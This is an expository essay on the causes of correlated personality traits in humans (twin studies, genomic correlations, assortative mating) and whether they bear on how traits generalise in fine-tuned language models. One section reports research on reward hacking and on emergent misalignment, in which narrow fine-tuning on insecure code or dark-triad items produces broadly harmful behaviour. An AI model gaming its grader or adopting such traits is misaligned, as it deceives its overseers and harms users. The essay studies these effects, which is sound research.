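# Why human traits cluster, and whether the causes carry over to language models

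## Correlated traits in people and the argument about language models

A personality trait is a lasting tendency to feel, think or act in a certain way, on which individuals differ. People who are high on one trait tend to be high, or low, on others, a pattern psychologists call trait covariation. In surveys, anxious people tend to be somewhat more aggressive and less conscientious than calm people, and less honest people tend to be more impulsive. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from human writing, and some researchers now suspect that training a model to behave well in one respect will improve its behaviour in others, much as good traits go together in people. Sceptics answer that the human pattern has causes that no language model shares.

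### Traits, correlations and factors

A trait shows up over time and across situations, unlike a mood or a single act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* gives the example of temperance. A temperate person eats moderately month after month, whether in restaurants, at home, in airports, with friends or alone, and is also moderate in drinking and sex. Cruelty and dishonesty count as traits by the same standard.

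Psychologists mostly measure traits with questionnaires, in which people rate how well a list of statements describes them. One common scheme, the Big Five, scores people on openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to feel anxiety and other unpleasant emotions). Another, HEXACO, has a sixth dimension, Honesty-Humility, which *The Illusion of Debiasing* (Feng, Fang and Evans, 2026) describes as sincerity, fairness and the avoidance of greed and entitlement.

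A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two traits go together across a group. To calculate it, researchers take how far each person is above or below the group average on each trait, in standard deviations (the typical spread), multiply the two values, and average the products over everyone. If people who are above average on one trait are mostly above average on the other, the products are mostly positive and so is the correlation. The same calculation in the questionnaire's raw units gives the covariance, hence the word "covariation".

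*How the Big Five personality traits related to aggression* reports correlations of .37 between neuroticism and aggression, −.36 between neuroticism and conscientiousness, and −.17 between conscientiousness and aggression in a sample of 839 people. By the rule of thumb in that study, .10 is small, .30 medium and .50 large. If the scores follow bell curves, a correlation of .37 means that about 62 of every 100 people with above-average neuroticism are also above average in aggression, compared with 50 if the traits were unrelated. Of 100 people with above-average conscientiousness, about 55 are below average in aggression and 45 are above, so the tendency is weak.

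Other data show a similar pattern. *A meta-analysis on individual differences in primary emotional systems*, which pools results from about twenty samples, reports that anger correlates at −.41 with agreeableness and −.17 with conscientiousness. The size of such correlations depends on the questionnaire. In *Psychometric Evaluation of Chinese-Language 44-Item and 10-Item Big Five Personality Inventories*, the correlations among the five traits averaged .33 in absolute value on the 44-item version but only .10 on the 10-item one, probably because two questions per trait give a noisy measurement. *Accounting for Individual Differences in Decision-Making Competence* cites earlier findings that people low in Honesty-Humility are more impulsive, take more ethical and health risks, and score higher on the "dark triad" of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency toward cold manipulation).

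When several measures correlate, researchers often summarise what they share with a factor. The three traits above are enough to show how this works. Turn conscientiousness around so that it reads as carelessness, and all three correlations become positive: .37, .36 and .17. Now suppose that one unseen factor correlates *a* with neuroticism, *b* with aggression and *c* with carelessness, and that the traits have nothing else in common. The correlation between any two traits must then equal the product of their correlations with the factor:

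*a* × *b* = .37, *a* × *c* = .36, *b* × *c* = .17

The solution is *a* ≈ .89, *b* ≈ .42 and *c* ≈ .41. The factor reproduces the data perfectly, but with three equations and three unknowns, there are no data left to test it against. With more traits, the fit becomes a real test, but passing it still does not show that the factor is a cause. Suppose there were no hidden factor, and anxiety itself made people both more aggressive and more careless. Aggression and carelessness would then correlate at .37 × .36, or about .13, which is not far from the observed .17. A factor is a statistical summary, and quite different causes can produce the same one.

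### Differences between people and changes within one

All of these figures compare different people with each other, so they aren't enough to predict what would happen if one person changed. The −.17 correlation between conscientiousness and aggression may arise because conscientiousness restrains aggression, in which case making someone more conscientious would make him less aggressive. But it could also arise because a calm childhood home encourages conscientiousness and discourages aggression. In that case, a course in time management would make him more punctual without changing his temper.

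A correlation across people can even have the opposite sign from the relationship within each person. In *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013) repeat a hypothetical case from earlier work in which coffee raises everyone's neuroticism, but heavy coffee drinkers are less neurotic on average because people who worry little about their health drink more coffee. They also give examples from data. Children with higher IQ scores drink more alcohol as adults, yet alcohol impairs people's performance on mental tests. People who respond faster on cognitive tasks are generally also more accurate, but any one of them who speeds up makes more mistakes.

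Likewise, a factor that fits the differences between people may not describe how each person varies over time. Kievit and colleagues cite simulations in which every individual varies over time along two, three or four dimensions, yet a single factor adequately fits the differences between individuals. They also describe a study that measured the same people repeatedly on extraversion and neuroticism. Two dimensions described the differences between those people but did not accurately describe how each of them varied from one occasion to the next. A finding about a group is certain to apply to its members only if the data are ergodic, which roughly means that every member follows the same process and that the process stays stable over time. Human data seldom meet this strict statistical condition.

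Evidence is limited on how often correlations across people fail to hold within individuals, partly because psychology has mostly relied on comparisons between people, as *Averting the Next Credibility Crisis in Psychological Science* argues. *Person, Population, Mechanism* summarises one study of the question, which used six samples. Across people, fear and avoidance correlated only positively. Within individuals over time, the results were mixed. One subgroup showed no correlation, and a few people were more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid.

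Even a correlation within one person doesn't show what an intervention would do. Poor sleep may make someone anxious and irritable on the same days, but treating the anxiety could still leave the irritability unchanged. This matters for the comparison with language models because training is an intervention on a single system.

### How developers build a language model

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine those probabilities. Before training, the weights are random, so the predictions are useless.

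Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. A program feeds it passages from books, news articles, computer code and web forums, and compares its probabilities with the word that really came next. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true word. A probability of 0.20 gives an error of 1.61, and 0.21 gives 1.56. Gradient descent is the procedure that brings the error down. For each weight, the program calculates a slope: how steeply the error would rise or fall if that weight alone grew by a tiny amount. It then shifts every weight slightly in whichever direction lowers the error,

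new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

and goes on to the next batch of passages. No single step accomplishes much. After an enormous number of them the predictions are very good.

A language model has to learn a lot to predict text well. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, give the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a model can continue correctly only if it has learned how multiplication works. They also describe a short story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model needs some representation of what Linda believes and what David wants. The essay compares a pretrained model to an author who has to keep track of the psychology of many characters. Such a character, with its bundle of traits, is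 called a persona.

A pretrained model will continue any text in any voice, which makes it an unreliable assistant. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. To make a chatbot, developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant, using gradient descent again to adjust the weights so that helpful and accurate replies become more probable and harmful ones less so. In some versions the model imitates example answers, and in others it writes its own and a person or another program grades them. The model doesn't have separate weights for cookery, law and honesty, so an adjustment that changes its replies on one subject can change them on others. Knowing the training procedure isn't enough to predict whether this will happen or in which direction the replies will change.

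### The hope

People often infer one trait from another with moderate confidence. For example, they expect someone who hands in a lost wallet to also tell her employer the truth. Marks and colleagues think that fine-tuning works in a similar way, with each training example serving as evidence about the assistant's character. One can ask what sort of character would give a particular reply to a question, and then expect training on that reply to make the assistant more like that character, even in situations the examples don't cover. OpenAI gives much the same advice in *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), which is to ask what sort of person would excel at the training task and how that person would behave elsewhere.

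This argument requires that honest characters in the training text are more often kind, and that the model has learned this association. It does not require that making a person more honest would make her kinder, because the model uses the correlation across people as evidence about who is speaking.

Correlated traits could be useful in training because some kinds of good behaviour are very hard to train directly. In *A Case for Model Persona Research*, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how advanced AI might cause large-scale suffering, gives the example of reward hacking, in which a model earns high marks by exploiting flaws in the grading. Training this away directly would require tasks with no exploitable flaws, which are hard to design. If personas are "collections of correlated propensities", as the group loosely defines them, developers might be able to train the traits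 they can check and get the correlated ones as well. The group thinks our knowledge of people is a useful guide to which traits are correlated, at least in present models, but it allows that much more capable systems could have personas alien to human intuition.

Clustered traits can also make a model's behaviour worse. Researchers have found that fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, such as insecure computer code, sometimes produces broad harmful behaviour, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on questionnaire items for the dark triad, a cluster of human traits, in some cases using as few as 36 items. The models' behaviour shifted on measures outside the questionnaire, in ways that resembled the behaviour of people with dark traits. Because the items already described antisocial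 people, generalising from them to antisocial behaviour is a smaller step than generalising from insecure code to broad harmful behaviour.

Evidence that good traits cluster in language models has come more slowly. Qureshi, introducing an interview with Owain Evans, whose team works on emergent misalignment, calls it a "tantalising possibility" that good behaviour might generalise as well. Some firm pessimists about AI partly agree. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the finding a minor positive update because it suggests that tuning a model to act well in one respect could improve its behaviour in others. The page also expresses doubt that a model's internal notion of goodness matches actual goodness, and that such a notion would reliably govern a far more capable system.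 These concerns are about superintelligence and would apply whatever causes the correlations in humans.

### The objection from origins

Another objection, parts of which appear in several separate debates, concerns where human traits come from. *Does Claude care about others the same way humans do?* traces human empathy partly to kin selection, in which evolution favours helping relatives because they share many of the same genes. It expects an AI system's version of caring to diverge from ours once the system is much more powerful. *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* stresses that training a model differs greatly from how a human learns. *The heritability of human values* criticises a theory of value formation popular among alignment researchers for treating the human mind as close to a blank slate, when behaviour genetics studies find that genetic differences explain part of the variation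 in many human values. Even Marks and colleagues concede that training a language model is quite unlike biological evolution or human learning.

Put together, the objection runs:

1. Human traits covary.
2. They do so because of genes, evolution and upbringing.
3. Language models have no genes, no evolutionary past and no upbringing.
4. So the human pattern gives no reason to expect the same pattern in language models.

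The conclusion is only that the clustering of traits in people is no evidence that traits cluster in language models, though a model could still turn out to have clustered traits.

Premise 2, on the causes of the human pattern, needs the most testing because it combines several explanations that could fail separately. The sections on shared genes, fast and slow life strategies, reputation and partner choice, correlated behaviours in animals, and early self-control each test one of them. The figures above seem to support premise 1, but the size and unity of the clusters are open to challenge. The section on mate choice and diagnosis examines whether some genetic correlations are inflated, and the one on reputation also examines how far moral traits form a single cluster. Premise 3 is literally true, but the sections on what language records about traits, training with text, and early and late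 experience test whether anything in a model's history has effects comparable to those of the human causes. Direct comparisons of trait correlations in models and in people then test the expectation dismissed as groundless in the conclusion, 4, and the section on different causes examines whether that conclusion follows from the three premises.

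## How shared genes make traits correlate

Genes have more data behind them than any other cause the sceptics list. Most psychological traits are partly heritable, meaning that some of the differences between people in a given population are associated with genetic differences. Heritability alone doesn't make traits correlate, because two heritable traits could depend on entirely different stretches of DNA. Genes link two traits through pleiotropy, in which one genetic variant (a spot where people's DNA differs) affects both.

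A genetic correlation summarises this across the whole genome. If a geneticist could add up all the genetic influences on each person's anxiety into one score, and all those on their aggression into another, the genetic correlation would be the correlation between the two scores across people. Two traits can share all their variants and still have a genetic correlation of zero, if half of the variants push both traits in the same direction and the other half, equally strong, push them in opposite directions.

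### Finding shared genes with twins

Nobody can observe those scores directly, so researchers long relied on twins. The standard model divides the variance in each trait into three shares: genes, the environment that siblings in a family have in common, and the environment peculiar to each individual, which also takes in measurement error. Let *a*, *c* and *e* be the square roots of these shares. The observed correlation between trait 1 and trait 2 is then

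r_P = a₁·a₂·r_A + c₁·c₂·r_C + e₁·e₂·r_E

where r_A is the genetic correlation, and r_C and r_E are the matching correlations for the family and individual environments.

If two traits have heritabilities of .5 and .4, a genetic correlation of .6, an individual-environment correlation of .1 and no family effect, the genetic term is √.5 × √.4 × .6, or about .27. The individual-environment term is √.5 × √.6 × .1, or about .05. The observed correlation is their sum, about .32, and genes account for more than four fifths of it. If both heritabilities were only .1, the same genetic correlation would contribute just .06, so a high genetic correlation doesn't by itself mean that genes explain much of the observed correlation.

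To estimate r_A, researchers compare identical twins, who share all their variants, with fraternal twins, who on average share half of the variants on which people differ. They measure the correlation between one twin's anxiety and the *other* twin's aggression. In the example, it would be .27 for identical pairs and half that, about .13, for fraternal pairs. Doubling the difference between these correlations gives the genetic term of .27, and dividing that by √.5 × √.4 gives the genetic correlation of .6. The heritabilities come from the same doubling applied to one trait at a time. If the fraternal correlation were .20 instead, doubling the difference would give only .14 for genes, and researchers would attribute the remaining .13 to the family environment.

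The method assumes that parents and teachers don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the traits. If they do, the method counts the effect as genetic. It also assumes that genetic effects add up and that people don't choose partners who resemble them.

### What twin studies found

Krueger, Hicks and colleagues (2002), in *Etiologic Connections Among Substance Dependence, Antisocial Behavior, and Personality*, fitted a model of this kind to data from 17-year-old twins. Alcohol and drug dependence, antisocial behaviour and a disinhibited personality all loaded on one factor, though each also had influences of its own. Genetic differences accounted for about 81% of the variance in the factor, well above the usual heritability of a single trait, partly because a factor leaves out the measurement error in each scale.

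A single inherited capacity for self-control may not explain the whole cluster. In *Executive Functions and Impulsivity as Transdiagnostic Correlates of Psychopathology in Childhood*, Freis, Morrison and colleagues (2022) studied American children aged 9 and 10, including 749 twin pairs. They measured control with laboratory tasks that require children to keep a goal in mind despite distraction, and with a questionnaire about impulsive behaviour. They found no significant genetic correlation between the two measures. But poor task performance and some kinds of impulsivity each predicted disruptive and aggressive behaviour, and the twin analyses suggested that both links were genetic in origin.

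These findings are compatible, because two traits that each have a genetic correlation of .5 with a third can have a genetic correlation with each other anywhere from −.5 to 1. With only 749 pairs, the study could easily have missed a small genetic correlation, and earlier work on adults, which the paper cites, found a modest one. Still, "self-control" looks like at least two partly separate things that contribute to the same problems.

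People who meet the criteria for one mental disorder often meet them for others. The p factor is a general factor summarising what all the measured forms of disorder have in common. Allegrini, Cheesman and colleagues (2019), in *The p factor*, studied it in about 7,000 British twin pairs, using ratings by parents, teachers and the children themselves at ages 7, 9, 12 and 16. The p factor was 50–60% heritable at every age and for every kind of rater. Genetic influences on it were fairly stable, with correlations of .49 to .78 between ages. Each measure also had substantial genetic influences of its own.

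The factor's makeup depended on who filled in the forms. Conduct problems, antisocial behaviour, psychopathic tendencies and autism traits loaded highest in parents' and teachers' ratings, while depression, anxiety and emotional problems loaded highest in the children's own ratings. Teachers' and children's overall scores correlated at only about .1 to .2. Each set of ratings produced a general factor with a heritability of 50–60%, but these were hardly the same factor, despite their similar heritability.

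*Exploring the genetic etiology across the continuum of the general psychopathology factor* (Liu, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 2024) used psychiatrists' diagnoses from Swedish health registers instead of questionnaires. Among 17,170 twin pairs, the number of diagnoses a person had, out of ten, was 41% heritable. All ten diagnoses loaded positively on a general factor, from .35 for eating disorders to .68 for depression and drug misuse. Heritability was about the same among only the twins with extreme scores, which suggests that people with many diagnoses have more of the same kind of genetic risk as people with few.

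The p factor also shares some of its genetic influences with ordinary personality. Waaktaar, Skaug and Torgersen (2025), in *The etiological relationship between the general factors of psychopathology and personality*, followed 1,538 Norwegian twin pairs between the ages of 12 and 22. They extracted one general factor from symptoms such as depression, delinquency and substance abuse, and another from the Big Five. Genes explained most of the stable differences in both factors, but only about a quarter of those stable genetic influences were shared.

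### From twins to genomes

Twin studies can show that two traits share genes without identifying any of them. A genome-wide association study looks for specific genetic variants by testing whether each of millions is more common in people with a disorder, or in people who score higher on a trait. The effects are tiny. In the largest study of personality so far, discussed below, a typical variant associated with extraversion would move a person from the 50th percentile to the 50.35th.

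Linkage disequilibrium score regression combines these tiny effects into a genetic correlation. Variants that lie close together on a chromosome tend to pass from parent to child together, a pattern called linkage disequilibrium. A variant with no effect of its own can therefore be associated with a trait because a neighbour affects that trait. Each variant's score is the sum of its squared correlations with nearby variants, so a high-scoring variant reflects the effects of many neighbours. If many variants affect both anxiety and aggression in the same direction, high-scoring variants should on average be more strongly associated with both.

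For each variant, the researcher multiplies its test statistic for one trait by its test statistic for the other, then plots these products against the scores. The slope of the line, suitably scaled, is the genetic covariance. Overlap between the people in the two studies raises the products for all variants alike, which shifts the line upward without tilting it. Dividing by the heritabilities turns the covariance into a correlation:

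genetic correlation = genetic covariance ÷ √(heritability of trait 1 × heritability of trait 2)

With a genetic covariance of .02 and heritabilities of .08 and .05, the genetic correlation is about .32. These heritabilities include only the effects of common variants, and they are much smaller than estimates from twin studies. For the p factor, Liu and colleagues cite heritability ranges of 16–38% from genomic data and 43–60% from twin studies. Genome-based correlations therefore describe only part of the genetic influence, and the correlation could be different for rarer variants.

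Researchers can estimate a genetic correlation without measuring both traits in the same people. One study can supply the results for schizophrenia and another, with different participants, the results for nicotine dependence. The correlation then can't come from some respondents' tendency to tick every box on a form.

Selzam, Coleman and colleagues (2018), in *A polygenic p factor for major psychiatric disorders*, compared this method with others. The average genetic correlation between disorders was .49 in data on more than three million Swedish siblings and half-siblings, but .24 with linkage disequilibrium score regression. Much of the difference seems to come from the choice of disorders, since the Swedish data included drug abuse, alcohol abuse and violent crime. All the methods put schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and depression closest together. Allegrini and colleagues later tested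 whether a genetic p factor predicts problems in individual children. For each child, they added up the variants associated with eight mostly adult disorders, weighted by effect, and took what the eight totals had in common. The resulting score predicted the children's general level of problems at every age but explained less than 1% of the differences between them.

### Fourteen disorders and five factors

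Researchers use genomic structural equation modelling to look for factors in a table of genetic correlations, as with the three traits in the previous section. Fourteen disorders give 91 correlations, enough that a factor model could fail to fit them. The method can also check single variants. If one disorder loads .8 on a factor and another loads .4, a variant that acts through the factor should affect the first roughly twice as much as the second. A variant that clearly breaks this pattern doesn't act through the factor, or at least not only through it.

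The largest study of this kind is by Grotzinger, Werme and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the genetic landscape across 14 psychiatric disorders*, who pooled data on about a million cases. Five factors fitted best:

- compulsive disorders (anorexia, obsessive–compulsive disorder and, more weakly, Tourette's syndrome and anxiety)
- schizophrenia and bipolar disorder
- neurodevelopmental disorders (autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and, more weakly, Tourette's)
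- internalizing disorders (depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder)
- substance use disorders (alcohol, cannabis, opioids and nicotine, with a smaller contribution from attention deficit hyperactivity disorder)

On average, the five factors explained about 66% of the genetic variance that common variants capture in a disorder, but only 13% for Tourette's syndrome.

The five factors correlated with one another, up to .60 for internalizing and substance use, so Grotzinger and colleagues also fitted a model with a p factor above them. Internalizing loaded .95 on p, and the other four loaded between .50 and .63. Squaring these loadings shows that p accounts for 90% of the genetic variance in internalizing but only 25–40% in each of the others, so p is close to being the internalizing factor. The genetic correlation of p was .64 with neuroticism and .62 with loneliness, which fits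 an older suggestion that p is a general tendency toward negative emotion.

The evidence from single variants is also divided. The study found 160 places in the genome associated with p, and 117 whose effects differed significantly across the five factors and so did not fit p. In the model with five correlated factors and no p, only 33 places failed to fit. Even the most widely shared region, on chromosome 11, did not fit p, because it was associated with eight of the disorders but had no effect on the neurodevelopmental factor. Other exceptions have simple chemical explanations. Genes for breaking down alcohol affect alcohol use disorder in particular, and genes for nicotine receptors affect nicotine dependence.

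Genetic risk for one disorder usually raises the risk for others. When Grotzinger and colleagues compared disorders one region of the genome at a time, they found 458 significant correlations, and all but three were positive. The shared risk falls mostly into several clusters, with a weaker general component that consists largely of anxiety and depression. Almost all the data came from people of European descent, and mate choice may have inflated the correlations somewhat.

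### The Big Five share less

Disorders are a special case, and the hope about language models concerns ordinary traits such as honesty, kindness and conscientiousness. Genetic links among the Big Five personality traits are weaker than those among disorders. *A genome-wide investigation into the underlying genetic architecture of personality traits* (Gupta, Galimberti and Liu, 2024) reported a genetic correlation of −.51 between neuroticism and agreeableness, so the variants that make people anxious also tend to make them less agreeable. The other correlations were much weaker, including .21 between agreeableness and conscientiousness, −.12 between neuroticism and conscientiousness, and .01 between neuroticism and openness. The ten correlations average about .18 in absolute value.

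A much larger study found nearly the same average. *Robust inference and widespread genetic correlates from a large-scale genetic association study*, a May 2025 preprint by Schwaba, Clapp Sullivan and colleagues, combined 46 groups of participants, with 611,000 to 1.14 million people for each trait. The average genetic correlation, again ignoring signs, was .19, and 82% of the places in the genome that reached significance did so for only one of the five traits. *Nature* published the study in September 2026 as *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality*. The published version reports 1,260 associated variants, up from 1,257, and common variants still explain 4.8–9.3% of the variance in each trait.

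The 82% probably overstates how separate the traits are. A variant with a clear effect on neuroticism may also affect agreeableness too weakly to detect, especially since the neuroticism sample was almost twice as large. Schwaba and colleagues also found that the genes involved in the five traits overlapped heavily, even though the genetic correlations between the traits were modest. The same biological systems can evidently influence several traits without making them strongly correlated, because some variants shift two traits in the same direction and others shift them in opposite directions.

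The contrast with the disorders is partly due to how the measures were made. Psychologists arrived at the Big Five by looking for a few broad, largely distinct dimensions, so the correlations between them are low partly by design. Psychiatrists defined disorders by their symptoms, and several disorders share symptoms. Still, a genetic correlation of .19 does little to make good traits occur together. If both traits had a heritability of .4, it would contribute less than .08 to their observed correlation.

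In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), one referee wanted the authors to be more open about how little variance the genetic variants explain compared with twin estimates. Another noted that the genetic correlation between neuroticism in younger and older people was only .33. If that estimate holds up, a trait can overlap less genetically with itself at another age than with a different trait at the same age, and a genetic correlation between traits measured at one age may not hold at another.

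### Direct effects and chains of causes

A genetic correlation can arise in two ways. A variant may alter a brain process that affects anxiety and aggression separately, or it may directly affect only anxiety, which then makes people more aggressive. Geneticists call both cases pleiotropy, but only the second gives reason to expect that treating someone's anxiety would also make them less aggressive.

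Twin data offer a rough test of whether one trait causes the other. The two traits in the example had heritabilities of .5 and .4 and a correlation of .32. If the whole correlation existed because the first trait causes the second, anything that raised the first, whether a gene or an unlucky friendship, would raise the second in proportion. Half of the variance in the first trait is genetic and half comes from the individual environment, so each would contribute half of the correlation, or .16. That implies a genetic correlation of .36 and an environmental one of .29. The example had .6 and .1, which the first trait's effect on the second could not produce on its own. Measurement error makes the test less reliable. Error in the first trait counts as individual environment but has no effect on the second trait, so it lowers the environmental correlation and makes causation between the traits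 look more like direct pleiotropy.

Genome data allow another test, Mendelian randomization, which uses genetic variants as natural experiments. If neuroticism causes depression, every variant that raises neuroticism should also raise depression, and in the same ratio. For example, variants that raise neuroticism by .01, .02 and .03 might raise depression by .005, .010 and .015. Gupta and colleagues ran the test in both directions and found that neuroticism appeared to raise the risk of depression and anxiety, and that both disorders appeared to raise neuroticism. Agreeableness appeared to lower the risk of both disorders, which also appeared to lower agreeableness.

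Effects in both directions could mean that neuroticism and depression or anxiety worsen each other. But we would also expect them if many of the variants act on a single disposition that questionnaires measure as neuroticism and clinicians diagnose as depression or anxiety. The ratios would then be steady even though neither causes the other. Waaktaar and colleagues measured the same twins three times, roughly two years apart, and found that changes in general personality did not lead to changes in general psychopathology, or the reverse. This is evidence against a strong causal effect between those two broad factors, at least in adolescence and over a couple of years, but it doesn't rule out effects between narrower traits.

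### Do genes merely mirror behaviour?

Turkheimer, Pettersson and Horn (2014), in *A Phenotypic Null Hypothesis for the Genetics of Personality*, doubt that genetic structure explains the structure of personality. Nearly every trait is heritable, so some genetic variance will appear wherever people differ. They think this variance reflects processes that psychologists can better describe at the level of the traits themselves, rather than a separate mechanism. For instance, if worrying makes people irritable, genes that increase worry will also correlate with irritability, and a factor analysis of the genetic correlations will produce the same cluster that appeared in the questionnaires.

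Cheverud's conjecture, a rule of thumb in evolutionary biology named after the biologist James Cheverud, lends this some support. It holds that observed correlations between traits are usually close enough to the genetic correlations to stand in for them. Human data often fit this pattern. Allegrini and colleagues call the two kinds of correlation in their twins "notably similar", and Schwaba and colleagues note that their average genetic correlation of .19 is close to the correlations found with questionnaires.

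The twin formula implies that, for two traits with the same variance shares, the observed correlation can equal the genetic correlation only if the environmental correlations, taken together, also equal it. So where the conjecture holds exactly, genes and environments produce the same pattern of correlations. One good explanation would be that both act through a process further downstream, such as the effect of worry on temper, and that this process links the traits.

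However, genetic correlations don't have to match the correlations between the traits themselves, and the match is often loose. In the previous section's study of 839 people, neuroticism and conscientiousness correlated at −.36, whereas their genetic correlation in Gupta and colleagues is −.12. Different questionnaires and samples may explain some of that gap.

DNA can also reveal things that behaviour does not. Psychiatrists have long argued over whether schizophrenia and bipolar disorder are separate illnesses, and they could not have learned from symptoms that the two are hard to tell apart at the level of single variants. When Grotzinger and colleagues compared pairs of disorders directly, more than 99% of the variants that distinguished one disorder from another came from pairs on different factors. This figure makes the five-factor model look slightly better than it should, because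 the comparison left out the three internalizing pairs as too similar to test. The shared risk for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder also involved genes active in excitatory neurons, a class of brain cells, which a correlation between symptoms could not show.

The objection therefore counts against treating a genetic factor as an independent cause merely because it is genetic. A genetic p factor may be no more a single thing than the p factor in questionnaires. The objection is weaker against the claim that some variants directly affect several traits, though it is still unclear how much of any given correlation arises that way.

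### What the mechanism requires

Shared genes make traits correlate only if individuals differ in what they inherit and those differences affect several traits in a consistent direction. A population of clones would have no genetic correlations because its members don't differ genetically. Copies of a language model have no DNA, but they resemble clones in that their weights are identical. If an experimenter edited a pleiotropic gene (one that affects several traits) in a single clone, several of its traits would still change together. The same effect can occur wherever one internal part serves several behaviours, whether or not that part is a gene.

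## How mate choice and diagnosis inflate genetic correlations

Two traits can be genetically correlated even if no genetic variant affects both. This happens when, for example, people with long schooling tend to have children with tall people, a pattern geneticists call cross-trait assortative mating. The usual methods for estimating genetic correlations assume that people pair up at random, so non-random pairing inflates their estimates of shared biology. Wrong or loose diagnoses can also inflate these estimates. Both problems mainly cast doubt on the genetic correlations between mental disorders.

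### One generation of matching

Suppose that no genetic variant affects both height and schooling. When a tall man and a well-educated woman have children, the children inherit variants for height from him and variants for schooling from her. Children of a short parent and a parent who left school early tend to inherit few of either. If there are many such couples, the two kinds of variant will occur together in the next generation more often than by chance.

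Border, Athanasiadis and colleagues simulated this process in *Cross-trait assortative mating is widespread and inflates genetic correlation estimates* (2022). In one simulation, both traits had a heritability of .5, and partners correlated at .5 both on the same trait and across the two traits. The result for the first generation can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

Let a person's genetic score be the sum of all the genetic influences on a trait, in standard deviations. With a heritability of .5, height correlates at √.5 with the genetic score for height, and likewise for schooling. One partner's height score and the other's schooling score therefore correlate at √.5 × .5 × √.5, or .25. A child's score is half the mother's plus half the father's, plus a random part that depends on which variants the child happens to get. The random parts for height and schooling are unrelated because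 they involve different variants. Covariance between the child's two scores can come only from the mother's height score with the father's schooling score, and from the father's height score with the mother's schooling score. Each contributes ½ × ½ × .25, which adds up to

covariance = ½ × .5 × .5 = .125

Partners also match on height itself, so more children get unusually high or low height scores, and the variance of the scores grows from 1 to 1.125. The same happens with schooling, so the correlation between the two scores is .125 ÷ 1.125, or .11, as in the simulation.

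In the next generation, some parents already carry variants for both traits and pass them on together, and new matching between partners adds to the effect. The correlation rises to about .18 after two generations and .24 after three.

### Why the estimates overshoot

Border and colleagues call this correlation between people's genetic scores the score correlation. It is what the previous section defined as the genetic correlation. Its rise to .24 is real, because people with many height variants in the simulated population do carry more schooling variants.

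The effect correlation compares variants instead of people. It is the correlation between each variant's effect on height and its effect on schooling. If the traits have no variant in common, the effect correlation is zero, and matching can't change that. Under random mating the two correlations are equal, so geneticists seldom distinguish them and usually interpret their estimates as effect correlations. In the simulation, linkage disequilibrium score regression, the method described in the previous section, estimated .21 after one generation and .44 after three, although the true effect correlation was still zero. Another common method estimated .15 and .30.

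The estimates go wrong because a genome-wide study measures associations. After one generation of matching, people with a given height variant also tend to carry more schooling variants, so the height variant is associated with schooling, about one ninth as strongly as with height. Schooling variants are associated with height in the same way. The regression method allows for correlations between neighbours on a chromosome, but these correlations extend across the whole genome. If *r* is the score correlation, a height variant has associations in the ratio 1 to *r* with height and schooling, and a schooling variant has them in the ratio *r* to 1. The correlation between the two columns of associations is then roughly

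2*r* ÷ (1 + *r*²)

When *r* is .11 this gives .22, and when *r* is .24 it gives .45, both very close to the simulated estimates. For small correlations, the estimate is about twice the score correlation because the false signal appears at both the height variants and the schooling variants. The method also exaggerates genuine overlap, estimating .62 after three generations when the true effect correlation was .25.

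### How much matching could explain

Border and colleagues measured how closely partners resemble each other on 20 traits in 40,697 British couples and on six psychiatric diagnoses in 373,283 Danish couples. These partner correlations accounted for 74% of the variance in the genetic correlation estimates for the same pairs of traits.

That doesn't mean that matching causes three quarters of every genetic correlation, because if two traits share genes and partners match on only one of them, one partner's first trait will still correlate with the other partner's second. Border and colleagues found that matching on a single trait fitted the data poorly, but a better test was how much genetic correlation matching could produce by itself. They simulated pairs of traits with no genetic variants in common, using the measured partner correlations and heritabilities, and compared the resulting estimates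 with the real ones. For 132 pairs of traits in British data, matching alone could produce about 25% of the real estimate on average.

Five simulated generations of matching could produce an average of 29% of the genetic correlation between two psychiatric disorders, but the share varied widely between pairs. It was only 21% for anxiety disorders and depression. For alcohol use disorder and schizophrenia it was 83% (margin of error 59% to 124%), so those two disorders may not share any genetic effects. The genetic correlation between schizophrenia and bipolar disorder was much too strong for matching to explain.

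These shares depend on strong assumptions in the simulations: couples match equally closely in every generation, they match on the traits themselves rather than on something like social class, and parents influence their children only through genes. Border and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are probably wrong for some pairs of traits, and that other histories of mating could also fit the data.

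People's genomes do, however, contain direct evidence of past matching between partners. Parents pass on different chromosomes independently, so under random mating a person's genetic score for height from the even-numbered chromosomes should be unrelated to her score for schooling from the odd-numbered ones. In the British data, such scores were often correlated across traits, and the correlations between partners' traits accounted for 48% of the variance in the strength of these score correlations.

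Few people look for a partner with a particular psychiatric diagnosis, but partners still tend to resemble each other in mental health. *Non-random mating patterns within and across education and mental and somatic health*, a study of Norwegian couples, found that partners correlated almost as strongly across different mental health conditions (a median of .13) as on the same condition (.14). It suggests that people pair up by overall mental health, probably through traits that depend on it, such as attractiveness. *Assortative Mating Across the Full Spectrum of Mental Disorders*, based on Finnish registers, also found widespread correlations across disorders. One more practical reason it mentions is that some people with severe disorders live in residential facilities, where most of the people they meet also have a diagnosis. Such general matching would make all disorders genetically correlated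 with one another and so contribute to the p factor.

### Tests within families

A parent passes on one of two copies of each variant at random. A girl who happens to inherit more height variants than her brother is no more likely to inherit more schooling variants too, regardless of how their parents chose each other. Comparisons within families can therefore separate genetic effects shared by both traits from correlations caused by mate choice.

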